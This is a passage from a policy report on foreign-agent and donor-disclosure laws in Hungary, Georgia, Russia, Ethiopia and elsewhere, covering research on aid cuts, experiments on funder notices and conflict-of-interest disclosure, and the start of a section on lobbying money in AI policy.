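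The ruling matters beyond Hungary because the Hungarian label was much milder than Russia's. It was accurate for every group it covered, but the judges still found it stigmatising, partly because the law as a whole treated foreign money as suspect. This objection would have been much weaker against a notice that named every large funder, Hungarian or foreign.

The government returned to the subject in December 2023 with the Sovereignty Protection Act. It cited a real case of hidden money, in which the opposition had received millions of dollars through a US nonprofit during the 2022 election campaign. One part of the Act addressed this case directly by making it a crime for candidates and parties to use foreign money in a campaign, punishable by up to three years in prison.

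The Act also created a Sovereignty Protection Office, which could investigate any person or organisation it suspected of serving foreign interests and publish its conclusions. The Office could not impose fines, but those it named had no legal remedy against its reports. In June 2024 it opened investigations of the anti-corruption group Transparency International Hungary and the investigative news site Átlátszó. That October, the European Commission sued Hungary at the EU Court of Justice, arguing that the Act violated several fundamental rights.

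In May 2025 a member of the governing party proposed a much stricter bill, which would have let the government list organisations whose foreign funding threatened Hungary's sovereignty. Listed groups would have needed official permission to accept money from abroad. The party postponed the vote in June, after large protests.

### Georgia

Georgia's governing party, Georgian Dream, tried to pass a foreign-agent law in 2023 and withdrew it after protests. The party succeeded in May 2024, when parliament overrode the president's veto. The law applied to nonprofits and media outlets that received more than 20 percent of their yearly income from abroad. They had to register as organisations "pursuing the interests of a foreign power" and let the Justice Ministry monitor their finances. The fine for refusing was 25,000 lari, about $9,000.

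Georgia's government compared its law with FARA and said it wanted only transparency, while opponents called it "the Russian law". Both comparisons are partly right. The penalties were closer to Hungary's than to Russia's, and the law exempted groups that got less than 20 percent of their income from abroad. But like Russia's law, it treated foreign funding, even from European foundations, as proof that a group served a foreign power, whatever the group did with the money. The threshold protected few groups in practice, because Georgia has few domestic donors and most independent groups depended on foreign grants. Many refused to register, and the European Union in effect halted Georgia's progress towards membership.

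Critics had pointed out that the 2024 law was nothing like FARA. Georgian Dream responded in April 2025 by passing a second law, which it presented as a direct translation of the American one. This law does require an agency relationship and, like FARA, carries up to five years in prison. The Anti-Corruption Bureau, whose head the prime minister appointed, enforced it from May 2025.

Georgia's second law is a good test of how much FARA's text can achieve by itself. In the United States, courts and prosecutors limit FARA's broad wording, but Georgia's parliament could copy only the text. Georgian groups therefore had reason to fear that their government, already in open conflict with them, would apply the law as broadly as its wording allowed.

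That same month parliament also amended the law on grants to require foreign donors to get government approval before giving money to a Georgian group. This rule probably did more damage than either register, because it cuts off the money even if the recipient is willing to disclose it.

In June 2025 Georgia's Anti-Corruption Bureau obtained court orders for records from several civil society groups, including Transparency International Georgia. In August prosecutors froze the bank accounts of seven groups, among them the election monitor ISFED, the Social Justice Center and the women's rights group Sapari. The freezes came from a criminal investigation into alleged sabotage connected with street protests. They show that a government can use several laws against the same groups at once, and that records collected under one law may be used in a case under another, but they are not evidence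 of what the foreign-agent laws did.

### India, Nicaragua, Kyrgyzstan and El Salvador

Elsewhere the clearest effects come from laws that restrict foreign money as well as requiring groups to report it. India requires groups to hold a Home Ministry licence before they accept foreign donations, and the ministry has cancelled more than 20,000 licences, including that of the Centre for Policy Research, a leading think tank, in January 2024. Nicaragua passed a foreign-agent law in 2020 and has since closed thousands of organisations, including 1,500 on a single day in August 2024, though mostly under other rules on nonprofits. El Salvador's law of May 2025 taxes foreign payments to those it covers at 30 percent. Cristosal, the country's best-known human rights group, moved its staff abroad two months later, citing the law and the arrest of one of its lawyers. In April 2024 Kyrgyzstan adopted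 a law similar to Russia's early version, and the Open Society Foundations, founded by George Soros, closed its national foundation there within weeks.

### Which features turn disclosure into suppression

The table compares the main legal features of five laws as enacted. Hungary has since repealed its 2017 law, and Georgia's 2025 law largely follows the wording of FARA.

| Law | Trigger | Label | Who decides | Penalties | Exemptions | Appeal |
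|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, FARA | Political or related work at the order, request, direction or control of a foreign principal | Notice on materials distributed for the principal | The agent registers; the Justice Department may demand it | Up to 5 years in prison and $250,000 for wilful violations | Several, including some commercial, academic and registered lobbying work | Only a court can compel registration or convict |
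| Russia, 2022 | Any foreign support or "influence", with political activity or public speech | "Foreign agent" on all public material, and whenever others mention the person | Justice Ministry alone | Fines, closure, prison, loss of many civil rights | Officials emptied the 2012 exemptions of meaning | Russian courts, which the Strasbourg judges found gave no effective protection |
| Hungary, 2017 | Over about €22,100 a year from abroad | "Organisation in receipt of support from abroad" | The organisation registers, under threat of sanctions | Fines, then dissolution | Sports and religious associations | Courts |
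| Hungary, 2023 | Suspicion of serving foreign interests | None, but the office publishes its findings | Sovereignty Protection Office | None from the office; prison for foreign campaign money | None for charities or media | None against the office's reports |
| Georgia, 2024 | Over 20 percent of income from abroad | "Pursuing the interests of a foreign power" in the register | The organisation registers; the Justice Ministry can list it | Fines | Ordinary companies outside the media | Courts |

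The worst results came where being on a register brought further restrictions, such as a ban on teaching or advertising, or where officials could block funding. Registers alone did not cause most of the harm. Every law in the table except Hungary's 2023 Act has one, as do the lobbying systems of the European Union and the United States. The added restrictions do not help readers judge who paid for a message, so they are good evidence that a government wants something other than disclosure. They are also easy to spot in the text of a bill.

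The laws also differ in what officials have to prove. Under the Russian law they need no evidence that a foreigner influenced the group's work, and under Hungary's 2023 Act the office's suspicion is enough to start an investigation. FARA is better on this point, though its word "request" is vague. A threshold set as a fixed sum or share of income, as in Hungary in 2017 and Georgia in 2024, is much clearer. However, those two laws treated any group above the threshold as serving foreigners, which its funding alone can't establish. A threshold can safely be used to trigger a duty to publish donors' names and amounts.

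The wording of the label matters less than the amount of argument about it suggests. Hungary's neutral phrase did not save its law, and Russia's label would probably have remained dangerous with different wording as long as the listed people were losing their jobs, suppliers and advertisers. A worse problem is that the Russian label is used in place of the funder's name and the sum, so a reader can't tell a broadcaster financed by the US government from a monitor who sold some airline miles.

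Even a reasonable duty can be used to shut down a group if the costs are too high or the penalties come too soon. Fines for each unlabelled post can bankrupt a group within weeks, and a fixed audit fee takes up much more of a small group's budget than a large one's. Russian courts also fined people soon after they were listed as foreign agents, before they had a fair chance to learn the rules. American officials usually send a letter first and allow time to comply.

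All these laws single out foreign money. That is reasonable for elections, where most democracies restrict it, but applying the same approach to general advocacy leaves out domestic influence and makes it easier for governments to describe critics as outsiders. Between 2013 and 2015, while Russian groups were losing their foreign grants, the Russian state gave more of its own grants to friendly organisations, including a bikers' club that Putin supported, and the foreign-agent register did not cover that money.

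In a 2021 opinion on Russia, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, concluded that public disclosure requirements are justified only for political parties and for organisations that formally do paid lobbying. This limit would protect the groups that Russia closed, but it would also exempt a think tank that a company secretly pays to write a report and a nonprofit that runs advertisements without naming its donors. Russia's use of its law supports strict limits on what a government may do to the groups it lists, but it is weak evidence against asking every large advocacy group, whatever the source of its money, to name its main funders.

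## What statistical studies say about restrictions on foreign funding

Russia, Hungary and Georgia may not be typical, because they drew attention for the visible harm their laws did. Political scientists have tried to measure the usual effects by compiling data on laws that restrict nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) in many countries. Most of these laws limit foreign money, political activity or registration, which goes well beyond requiring groups to disclose their funders.

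### Who survived Ethiopia's 2009 law

Ethiopia's Charities and Societies Proclamation of 2009 classed any group that got more than 10 percent of its money from abroad as foreign. Donations from Ethiopians living abroad counted towards the limit, according to *Cutting civil society's lifeline*, a report by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups. Groups classed as foreign could not work on human rights, governance or conflict resolution. The law also capped administrative spending at 30 percent of a group's budget and banned anonymous donations.

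A 2015 article by Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash gives the most detailed account of what such a law does to individual organisations. It uses registration records and interviews held in Addis Ababa in August 2011 to study which groups survived. *Pushing Back or Backing Down?* (Right, Springman and Wibbels, 2025) cites it for the finding that only 12 or 13 of 125 local human rights and democracy groups re-registered. The number of local NGOs of all kinds fell by about a quarter between 2009 and 2011, from 2,275 to 1,701. The number of international NGOs barely changed, from 266 to 262, because the government let donor countries negotiate exemptions for them.

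Other counts differ widely. INCLUDE, a development research platform, summarises the same study but gives a fall of 45 percent. Devex's *A year on, NGOs still struggle in Ethiopia without Zenawi* cites an official who said that about 3,822 groups had shrunk to 1,500. Some of the vanished groups were "briefcase NGOs" that existed only on paper, so these figures overstate the loss of working organisations.

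Many surviving groups changed their work or how they described it. The easier option was to rebrand, for example by describing human rights projects as "development". Others restructured and moved to safer subjects, such as services for the poor or training for other NGOs. A register doesn't show these changes, because a group that drops human rights and teaches farming still counts as a survivor.

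The study has no comparison country, but it does allow a comparison within Ethiopia. The number of rights groups fell by 90 percent, while the number of NGOs as a whole fell by a quarter over the same two years. A general decline in NGOs is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop in rights groups. Some rights groups may still have closed out of fear of other measures, since the government had jailed prominent activists after the 2005 elections.

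Ethiopia repealed the law in 2019, so its effects can also be judged by what changed afterwards. ICNL's *From Legal Reform to Institutional Practice* (2026) reports case studies of 11 Ethiopian organisations. Ten organisations called renewed access to foreign funding the most important change, and seven described less self-censorship. The sample is tiny, it leaves out groups that never came back, and ICNL campaigns for laws like the one that replaced the old law. Still, groups returned to human rights work once they could legally take foreign money for it, which suggests that the money had mattered.

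### Which governments pass such laws

Dupuy, Ron and Prakash (2016), in *Hands Off My Regime!*, found that 39 of the world's 153 low- and middle-income countries restricted foreign funding of NGOs between 1993 and 2012. Countries that received more foreign aid were more likely to impose restrictions, especially after competitive elections. The researchers argue that governments know these laws may reduce their aid and damage their reputations, but pass them because they believe foreign funding helps their opponents.

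The political scientist Suparna Chaudhry studied when governments that want to suppress NGOs use law and when they use violence, using data on all but the smallest countries from 1990 to 2013. Governments became more likely to pass legal restrictions as elections grew more competitive, and more likely to attack activists when protests increased. She argues that violence deals with an immediate threat but can provoke a backlash, while a law takes time to pass but looks like ordinary regulation and can prevent threats from forming.

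Chaudhry's violence data come from Amnesty International's reports, so they miss attacks Amnesty never heard about. But both sets of findings imply that countries with these laws differed from their neighbours before the laws passed.

### How donors responded

Three research teams have tested whether governments that give aid punish countries for these laws or send more money to the groups under pressure, and they reached different answers.

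In *Do donors reduce bilateral aid to countries with restrictive NGO laws?*, Dupuy and Prakash (2018) followed 134 aid-receiving countries from 1993 to 2012. After a country restricted foreign funding of NGOs, the aid it received from other governments fell by 32 percent. The result held when they controlled for democracy and civil liberties. They concluded that donors were reacting to the loss of NGOs as delivery partners rather than to democratic decline.

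That explanation probably can't account for the whole fall. According to OECD data cited by Right and colleagues, NGOs delivered 5 percent of such aid in 2005 and 17 percent in 2017, so ending all aid through NGOs would not cut an average donor's total by a third. Either these countries relied on NGOs far more than most, or donors also cut other aid, or the estimate reflects the effect of something besides the law.

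Chaudhry and Heiss (2025), in *Are Donors Really Responding?*, also found that donors scaled back in restrictive countries but did not leave. Donors moved money from politically sensitive work to causes the government could accept. They also sent less through foreign NGOs and more through domestic ones, but the increase did not make up for the decrease. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers 148 countries from 1981 to 2013, Chaudhry and Heiss found that limits on advocacy reduced aid the most.

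The newest study, by Right and colleagues, has the most detailed data. It covers more than 2 million aid projects from 19 donors to 110 recipients between 2005 and 2019, sorted by donor, recipient and purpose. They separated the donors that spend the largest share of their aid on democracy, such as Sweden, from those that spend little on it, such as France. The laws had no effect on total aid, but the democracy-focused donors cut their democracy aid by about 70 percent, or roughly $3.3 million a year for the average donor-recipient pair. They cut aid through NGOs and other non-state channels, while democracy aid through the recipient government did not change.

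| Study | Countries and years | Laws counted | Aid measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dupuy and Prakash | 134 countries, 1993–2012 | Limits on foreign funding of NGOs | All aid from other governments | Down 32 percent |
| Chaudhry and Heiss | 148 countries, 1981–2013 | Limits on registration, funding and advocacy | Total aid, its purposes and its channels | Lower, and less for sensitive causes |
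| Right and colleagues | 110 countries, 2005–2019 | Any law that observers expected to restrict NGOs significantly | Aid from each donor to each recipient, by purpose | No change in total; democracy aid from democracy-focused donors down about 70 percent |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team measured. Democracy work is a small part of most aid budgets. A donor that spends 5 percent of its aid on democracy and cuts that by 70 percent reduces its total by only 3.5 percent, which a study of total aid could easily miss. The laws also differ, since a ban on foreign funding stops money directly, while a burdensome registration rule may not.

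These differences don't fully explain why one study found a 32 percent fall in total aid and another found none. The shift away from sensitive work is better supported, because two teams found it using different models.

The 70 percent figure also deserves some caution. Right and colleagues added one to each aid amount before taking its logarithm, to keep the years in which a donor gave nothing. With amounts in dollars, this counts a fall from $1 million to zero as about twenty times as large as a fall from $1 million to $500,000, so a few complete withdrawals can move the average a lot. When the researchers dropped the zeros, the result held under only one of their two definitions of a democracy-focused donor.

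The definition that failed this test classifies donors by their spending in that country just before the law. Unusually high spending tends to fall even without a law, so this definition may exaggerate the effect. The other definition uses the donor's worldwide budget and is more convincing.

A law's wording was a poor predictor of how donors responded. Ethiopia's law was among the harshest in the sample, yet only two of its five democracy-focused donors cut their democracy aid, because they could negotiate exemptions and pay international NGOs instead. Cambodia's 2015 law did not explicitly limit foreign funding, but all five of its democracy-focused donors cut their democracy aid by at least half, and two stopped it entirely. Sweden halved its spending there and ended all aid to the country in 2024.

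### Whether these laws predict wider repression

If governments use NGO laws to prepare for harsher measures, those laws should predict later abuses. Chaudhry and Heiss (2021), in *NGO Repression as a Predictor of Worsening Human Rights Abuses*, tested this with data from 1990 to 2013. They counted up to ten kinds of legal barrier in each country, such as a rule that NGOs need approval before accepting foreign money. They also used expert ratings of how much each government actually harassed civil society groups. They used these measures to predict the next year's level of political terror (a five-point scale covering political imprisonment, torture and killing) and a broader human rights score.

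Chaudhry and Heiss found that each additional legal barrier was associated with a drop of 0.013 points in the human rights score, about 5 percent of its typical value. A one-point rise in actual harassment was associated with a drop of about 0.05 points, roughly a quarter of the typical value. They conclude that harassment predicts the score better than laws do, and they state that neither estimate is causal.

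Neither measure made much difference to the accuracy of the forecasts. The researchers fitted their models on data up to 2010 and tested them on 2011 to 2013. A model with no information about civil society correctly predicted the level of political terror in 376 of 485 cases. Adding the count of legal barriers raised this to 378, while adding the harassment measure lowered it to 374.

The laws may predict so little partly because the models forecast only one year ahead. A one-year forecast would have missed the later effects of Egypt's 2002 law, which gave officials a veto over foreign money for NGOs. The government enforced it selectively for years while the number of NGOs grew. In December 2011, after the uprising that removed President Mubarak, security forces raided 17 NGO offices on the ground that the groups had not registered under the law.

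### Separating the law from the government that passed it

Governments choose whether to restrict NGOs, and the ones that do are not a random sample. Economists and political scientists call this a selection problem. Suppose a president who fears losing the next election decides to silence critics. Parliament passes a law restricting NGOs in March, the police arrest activists in June, and by December rights groups have closed and donors have left. A data set will show a law followed by harm, but some of that harm would have happened without the law.

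Ethiopia may soon provide another example. In June 2025 its Justice Ministry consulted on amendments to the 2019 law that would ban foreign funding for groups working on governance or elections, according to International IDEA's *Proposed legal changes threaten civil society* (2025). Amnesty International (2025) lists political advocacy and voter education among the targets. But Human Rights Watch's *Ethiopia* (2025) notes that security forces had already stepped up harassment of rights groups in the year before. If the amendments pass, a simple before-and-after comparison of groups would count some of the damage from that harassment as an effect of the law. The same comparison would overstate the benefits of the 2019 repeal, because it came with a new government and wider reforms.

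Researchers have several partial remedies. They can compare each country with its own past, which removes permanent differences such as geography or colonial history. They can also control for measured changes in democracy, as Right and colleagues did with indicators of election quality, press freedom and the jailing of journalists. The fall in democracy aid hardly changed. In a separate test, they compared each affected donor-recipient pair with a weighted mix of pairs in countries without such laws, and estimated a fall of 57 percent in the first year and 84 percent by the fifth.

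These checks make it less likely that general democratic decline explains the whole result. They can't rule out a cause that no index records, such as a private warning to an embassy. Controls can also hide part of a law's effect. For example, if an NGO law weakens the press by closing media groups, controlling for press freedom removes that part of the effect from the estimate.

The problem is harder for outcomes that the law affects less directly. Dupuy and Prakash (2020), in *Why Restrictive NGO Foreign Funding Laws Reduce Voter Turnout*, link the laws passed by 13 of Africa's 54 states to lower turnout. They suggest that NGOs without money do less to bring people together, and that citizens who see such a law expect a rigged election and stay at home. In the second case, voters are reacting to what the law reveals about the government, which they might have learned without it.

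A stronger test would compare countries that passed a law with countries where a similar bill narrowly failed. Kyrgyzstan's parliament narrowly rejected one in 2016, then passed a later version in 2024. There are few such cases, and the countries where bills fail may have stronger opposition to begin with. The data sets described here all end by 2019, so they don't cover Georgia's laws or the broadest version of Russia's.

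### What a democracy can learn from these studies

The donor studies cover countries that receive aid, where local money for advocacy is scarce and losing a foreign grant can force a group to close. An American or British charity can often look for another donor at home, so a legislature in a rich democracy cannot use these results to estimate the harm a disclosure rule would do.

The laws studied also differ from funding disclosure rules. None of the ten barriers that Chaudhry and Heiss counted is a duty to publish funders' names. Right and colleagues included only laws that observers at the time expected to make NGOs' work significantly harder, so their estimates don't cover mild disclosure rules. These teams did not measure any possible benefits, such as whether citizens learned who was funding a campaign or whether covert foreign influence fell.

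The research is more useful on how a law should be written. Ethiopia's results are a strong reason not to limit the subjects a group may work on based on where its money comes from. They also suggest that a government reviewing its disclosure law should ask groups which subjects they have dropped, because the number of registered groups can stay high even as they stop doing the work. Even the donor governments most committed to democracy aid mostly pulled back when the work became difficult, which is a warning to small groups with one large funder.

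Egypt's 2002 law supports Robinson's objection to broad laws whose effect depends on who enforces them. It did limited damage for nine years, until a different government chose to enforce it widely.

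## What experiments show about telling people who paid

Unlike the studies of restrictive NGO laws, experiments can measure how learning a funder's name affects what people do, by randomly choosing who learns it and comparing the groups. They test two of the claims used to argue for disclosure, that audiences use the information sensibly and that publicity does not drive away legitimate donors.

### Attack advertisements from unknown groups

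Voters often hold an attack advertisement against the candidate who runs it. The candidate can avoid that blame if a group with a bland name makes the same attack. According to Washington Monthly's *Are attack ads by independent groups more effective?* (2012), the political scientists Deborah Brooks and Michael Murov tested this on a large sample of US adults, using an invented race. Attacks from unknown groups worked better, on balance, than attacks from candidates. *Attacks without Consequence?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2015) reports three experiments with advertisements that differed only in their sponsor. Candidates again gained from letting a group attack for them, most likely because many voters did not connect the candidate with the group's advertisement.

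Naming a group's donors seems to shrink the advantage its attack ads have over a candidate's. In an experiment reported in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), people who learned who had funded an unknown group became more supportive of the candidate it attacked. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Ridout, Franz and Fowler found that group attacks were more effective than candidate attacks when viewers knew nothing about the donors, but equally effective when they did.

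Ridout and colleagues also compared groups that relied on small donors with groups that relied on large ones. Disclosure did not favour the small-donor groups, although its supporters would expect viewers to be more suspicious of a few rich funders than of many modest ones. This suggests that viewers may discount an advertisement because they are reminded that someone paid for it, whoever that was.

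The two teams then worked together on the wording of the notice itself. Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, recruited 2,020 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each watched a professionally made advertisement attacking an invented state senator, Mike Erickson. Some versions had no closing notice. Others ended with one of these:

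- the usual statement that a group named USA Forward had paid for it;
- the same statement, adding that USA Forward does not disclose its donors;
- a list of USA Forward's top donors and the sums they gave, starting with "Ted Clayton ($3 million)";
- a statement that Erickson's opponent had paid for it.

The advertisement cut Erickson's rating by more than one point on a five-point scale whichever notice it carried, and it did the least damage when his opponent sponsored it. Erickson kept about as many votes when viewers saw the top donors as when they saw his opponent's name, but the top-donor list did significantly better than only the notice that the group hid its donors. The gap between the list and the usual notice, which federal law already requires, could have been chance, so the study gives only weak support for replacing that notice.

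The usual notice had no measurable effect compared with no notice. Lesenyie, in a University of California policy brief on separate experiments, found the same in most comparisons. Viewers can't tell from a name like "USA Forward" whose interests the group represents.

These surveys share some limits. Participants watched an advertisement because a researcher asked them to, and gave their opinion minutes later. Voters at home see many advertisements, often while doing something else, and may have forgotten the notice by election day. On the other hand, Ted Clayton is fictional, so participants could react only to the size of his gift, while they would learn more from the name of a donor they had heard of. None of these experiments named an AI company or a philanthropy that funds AI safety work, and people may react quite differently to a company whose chatbot they use every day.

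### Candidates with anonymous backers

Voters also seem to judge candidates by how open their funding is. In *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information*, Wood (2022) asked 504 people to choose between two candidates in their own party's state senate primary. Some also saw grades from nonpartisan transparency advocates. One candidate got a C because groups with anonymous donors supported her, and the other got an A because she and her supporters disclosed more than the law required. The C lowered the first candidate's favourability by about 9 points, and the A raised the second's by about 5.

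In a larger experiment, 1,490 people compared pairs of candidates whose policies, experience and campaign finances varied at random. Breaking disclosure rules, for example by missing a filing deadline, made a candidate 12 percentage points less likely to win the comparison. Discouraging support from groups with anonymous donors made a candidate 6 points more likely to win. These effects barely changed when the respondent disagreed with the candidate about immigration or sex education, and Republicans rewarded openness nearly as much as Democrats did.

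Real voters rarely see a candidate's disclosure record in a neat list, and in a general election the party label would probably outweigh it. But some evidence comes from real elections. In the 1970s the FEC audited a random 10 percent of members of the House of Representatives. In a draft abstract on Election Law Blog, Abby Wood and Christian Grose call this the only randomised experiment that an agency has run on federal legislators and their voters. Wood reports that incumbents whose audits revealed violations won a smaller share of the vote at the next election. *Campaign Finance Transparency Affects Legislators' Election Outcomes and Behavior* (Grose and Wood 2021) found that legislators changed their behaviour too. The audits exposed broken rules, though, so they are weak evidence of how voters would react to a lawful donor's name.

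### Why a small average effect can still matter

Few voters are likely to have read an FEC audit, so they probably heard about the violations from newspapers or the incumbent's opponent. Most disclosure reaches the public through intermediaries like these, but survey experiments skip that step by showing people the information directly.

Suppose 100 people see a notice naming an advertisement's funder, and 97 ignore it. A survey would show a tiny average effect. But if one of the other three is a reporter, thousands of people may read about the funder the next day. If another works for a rival campaign, that campaign may name the funder in its next advertisement. Officials and their staff are also few, and one senator asking a lobbyist about a client can matter more than the opinions of many viewers.

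Filings can be useful to such readers even when they name few people. *Disclosure's Last Stand?*, in the Columbia Law Review, cites the tax return of the Judicial Crisis Network, a conservative group that campaigns over court appointments. According to the return, the group received just three donations in its 2015–2016 tax year, and one organisation gave $23.4 million, or 96.6 percent of its revenue. Hardly any voters would have looked that up, but anyone writing about the group could report that it depended almost entirely on one source.

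This argument holds only if someone reads the filing in time and it contains something worth reporting. Reporters and rivals also choose what to publicise, and rivals will choose whatever is most embarrassing. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What Social Science Tells Us About Forced Donor Disclosure*, a sceptical review from an association of donors, quotes two legal scholars who suspect that mandated disclosure is "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law". Their complaint applies best to notices that every consumer is supposed to read.

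### Advisers who admit an interest

A funding notice can also change the behaviour of the person who gives it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some of their 147 student participants were advisers, who could examine each jar closely. The others were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed what the coins were worth. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. In one of the groups with this conflict of interest, estimators could read about it in a bold line under the suggestion.

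| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy (disclosed) | Adviser gains from high guesses (not disclosed) | Adviser gains from high guesses (disclosed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

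Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators trusted the advisers less, but marked the suggestions down by only about $2.50 more. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and that others may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

The coin experiment is flawed because students tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the right answer. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16, although errors on individual jars were larger. The differences in earnings also fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

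A second experiment, in Cain's doctoral thesis, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the prices of four houses near the university, which had sold for $175,000 to about $200,000. Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $236,000 if nobody disclosed that incentive and $255,000 if they had to disclose it to the estimator in their own handwriting.

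The behavioural scientist Sunita Sah later repeated the house-price experiment. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosing their conflict of interest, which makes this the best-supported result in the series. She found little or no sign that disclosure changed recipients' behaviour. When she pooled her results with the original ones, recipients ended up with less money after disclosure than without it.

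Recipients may discount too little because they cannot easily ignore a number they have seen. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50 percent too high or too low. They warned some students that whoever supplied the figure wanted their answer to be too high, or too low. The warnings made no measurable difference, and the students' answers still followed the figure.

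Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest reduced bias in advice where advisers saw their role as putting clients first, and increased it where self-interest seemed normal. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue, however, that the experiments most favourable to disclosure made lying too easy to detect. In one, advisers knew a narrow range for the right answer, and later feedback revealed any advice outside it. In another, recipients could have dishonest advisers punished automatically.

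Cain was defending his own findings, but the objection fits policy advice well. Nobody can quickly check a think tank's forecast of what an AI licensing law would cost, or a safety group's estimate of the risk without one, and the people who write them may sincerely believe them. Reputation might restrain these advisers, since they want officials to listen to them again. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, another coin-jar study, Deck and Tracy warn that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

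The results apply most directly to a lobbyist who tells an official face to face who is paying. A lobbyist whose client appears only in a government database has less reason to feel that the official has been warned. But the official may not have seen the entry, so disclosure also gives the official less protection.

### Research papers and sponsored posts

A field trial at a medical journal comes closer to the way people read think-tank reports. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* from 2014 to 2018. For each manuscript, some reviewers received the authors' statements of their financial interests and others did not. Reviewers who saw the statements gave an average score of 2.74 out of 5, against 2.70 from those who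 did not. For manuscripts with a declared conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85. Neither difference could be distinguished from chance. In a follow-up survey, reviewers said that conflicts mattered and that they could correct for them, but their scores showed no correction.

Earlier experiments had mostly found that doctors trusted research less after learning of a conflict of interest. But those studies used short, invented summaries, often several in a row, so participants could probably guess what the researchers were testing. The trial's result is not necessarily bad news, since reviewers who read the methods closely may not have needed the funding statement. Congressional staff who skim a report's summary can't judge the report that way.

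Disclosing sponsorship in an online post can even help the sponsor. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, ran a field study and five experiments with blog posts. Compared with readers who saw no disclosure, those who saw a short, clear one trusted the blogger more and thought better of the sponsor. They seem to have taken sponsorship as a sign of expertise. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about the disclosure. Requiring paid influencers to label their posts about AI regulation would therefore inform careful viewers but might make the posts more persuasive to everyone else.

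### What the word "foreign" adds

Twitter began marking some accounts as "state-affiliated media" in August 2020. Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, tested copies of those tags on 2,555 Americans in May 2022. Participants rated the accuracy of false tweets from 1 to 4. The average rating was 1.92 with no tag, 1.99 with a Chinese state-media tag and 1.98 with a Serbian one, differences too small to matter. A fact-check label under the tweet lowered the average to 1.73.

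Most participants probably did not notice the tags, which were small and grey. Only 15 to 31 percent of those shown a tag correctly reported afterwards that they had seen one. More conspicuous labels, including one with a red alert symbol, had worked better in earlier studies, but those studies used only Russian outlets.

The effect of a state-media label that people notice depends on the country. *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling*, by Moravec and colleagues, combined two experiments with data from Facebook. Labels reduced engagement with posts when users noticed them and disliked the country, as with Russia and China. If users liked the country, as with Canada, a label might increase engagement. Betzer and colleagues cite another study in which tags made posts from democratic countries' state media seem more accurate but had no effect on posts from authoritarian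 countries' state media.

These results suggest that people who see only a country label mostly apply their existing opinion of that country. The word "foreign" is even vaguer. Unlike a neutral statement of funding, it would put the same label on an AI policy charity with a British grant and one with a Chinese government grant. In Barry Keene's Gallup poll and in the Russian survey on "foreign agents", the official wording also implied much more than the facts about money.

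Platform labels are a rough guide to this problem, because they mark outlets that a government owns or controls, a much closer tie than a grant. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Facebook failing to label 91% of posts containing Russian propaganda about Ukraine* (2022) counted posts that shared Russian state-media articles and found that most had no label. The group campaigns for stricter moderation, so it had an interest in the result. A label on an outlet's own account can easily disappear when someone else shares the article, and funded reports also usually reach readers through someone else.

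### Whether donors stop giving

The evidence on whether disclosure deters donors is thinner. *In the Shadows of Sunlight* (Wood and Spencer, 2016) used records of individual contributions to state elections between 2000 and 2008 to test whether past donors became more likely to stop giving in states that strengthened their disclosure rules, compared with states that did not. Donors dropped out at a rate about 2 percentage points higher than expected, according to an account of the study by USC Gould School of Law, where Wood teaches. Wood considers this a very small harm to privacy.

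Candidates seem to expect a larger effect on donations. *Disclosing disclosure* (2014) describes a planned field experiment in which 2012 congressional campaigns would tell potential donors that their address, employer and other details would appear online, and researchers would measure the effect on donations. It never took place because the candidates were afraid to tell donors this. The researchers took their fear as indirect evidence that privacy worries hold back even small donors. It is better evidence of what candidates believe, since a fundraiser would avoid almost any message that gives people a reason to hesitate.

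Wood and Spencer measured what people actually did, so their figure deserves more weight. But it covers only people who had already given to a candidate, most of them knowing that their names might become public. Anyone frightened by publicity had probably not given at all. Donors to 501(c)(4) groups and contested charities have not faced that choice, because the law has kept their names private. A rule requiring disclosure of their names could deter many more than 2 in 100, particularly if, like the donors in the *Bonta* case, they had reason to expect threats.

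## What public filings show about money in AI policy

Voters and officials can take a donor's identity into account only if a public record names the donor. On AI policy, the fullest records are lobbyists' quarterly reports to Congress and super PACs' filings with the FEC. Neither set divides neatly into industry and its critics. For example, Anthropic competes with OpenAI but is also the largest known funder of the main election network campaigning for stricter AI rules.

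### Lobbying by AI companies and safety groups

Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The total is approximate because each lobbying report gives one sum for all the work a client paid for that quarter. To get a figure for AI, researchers have to either count the full amount on every report that mentions AI or estimate AI's share.

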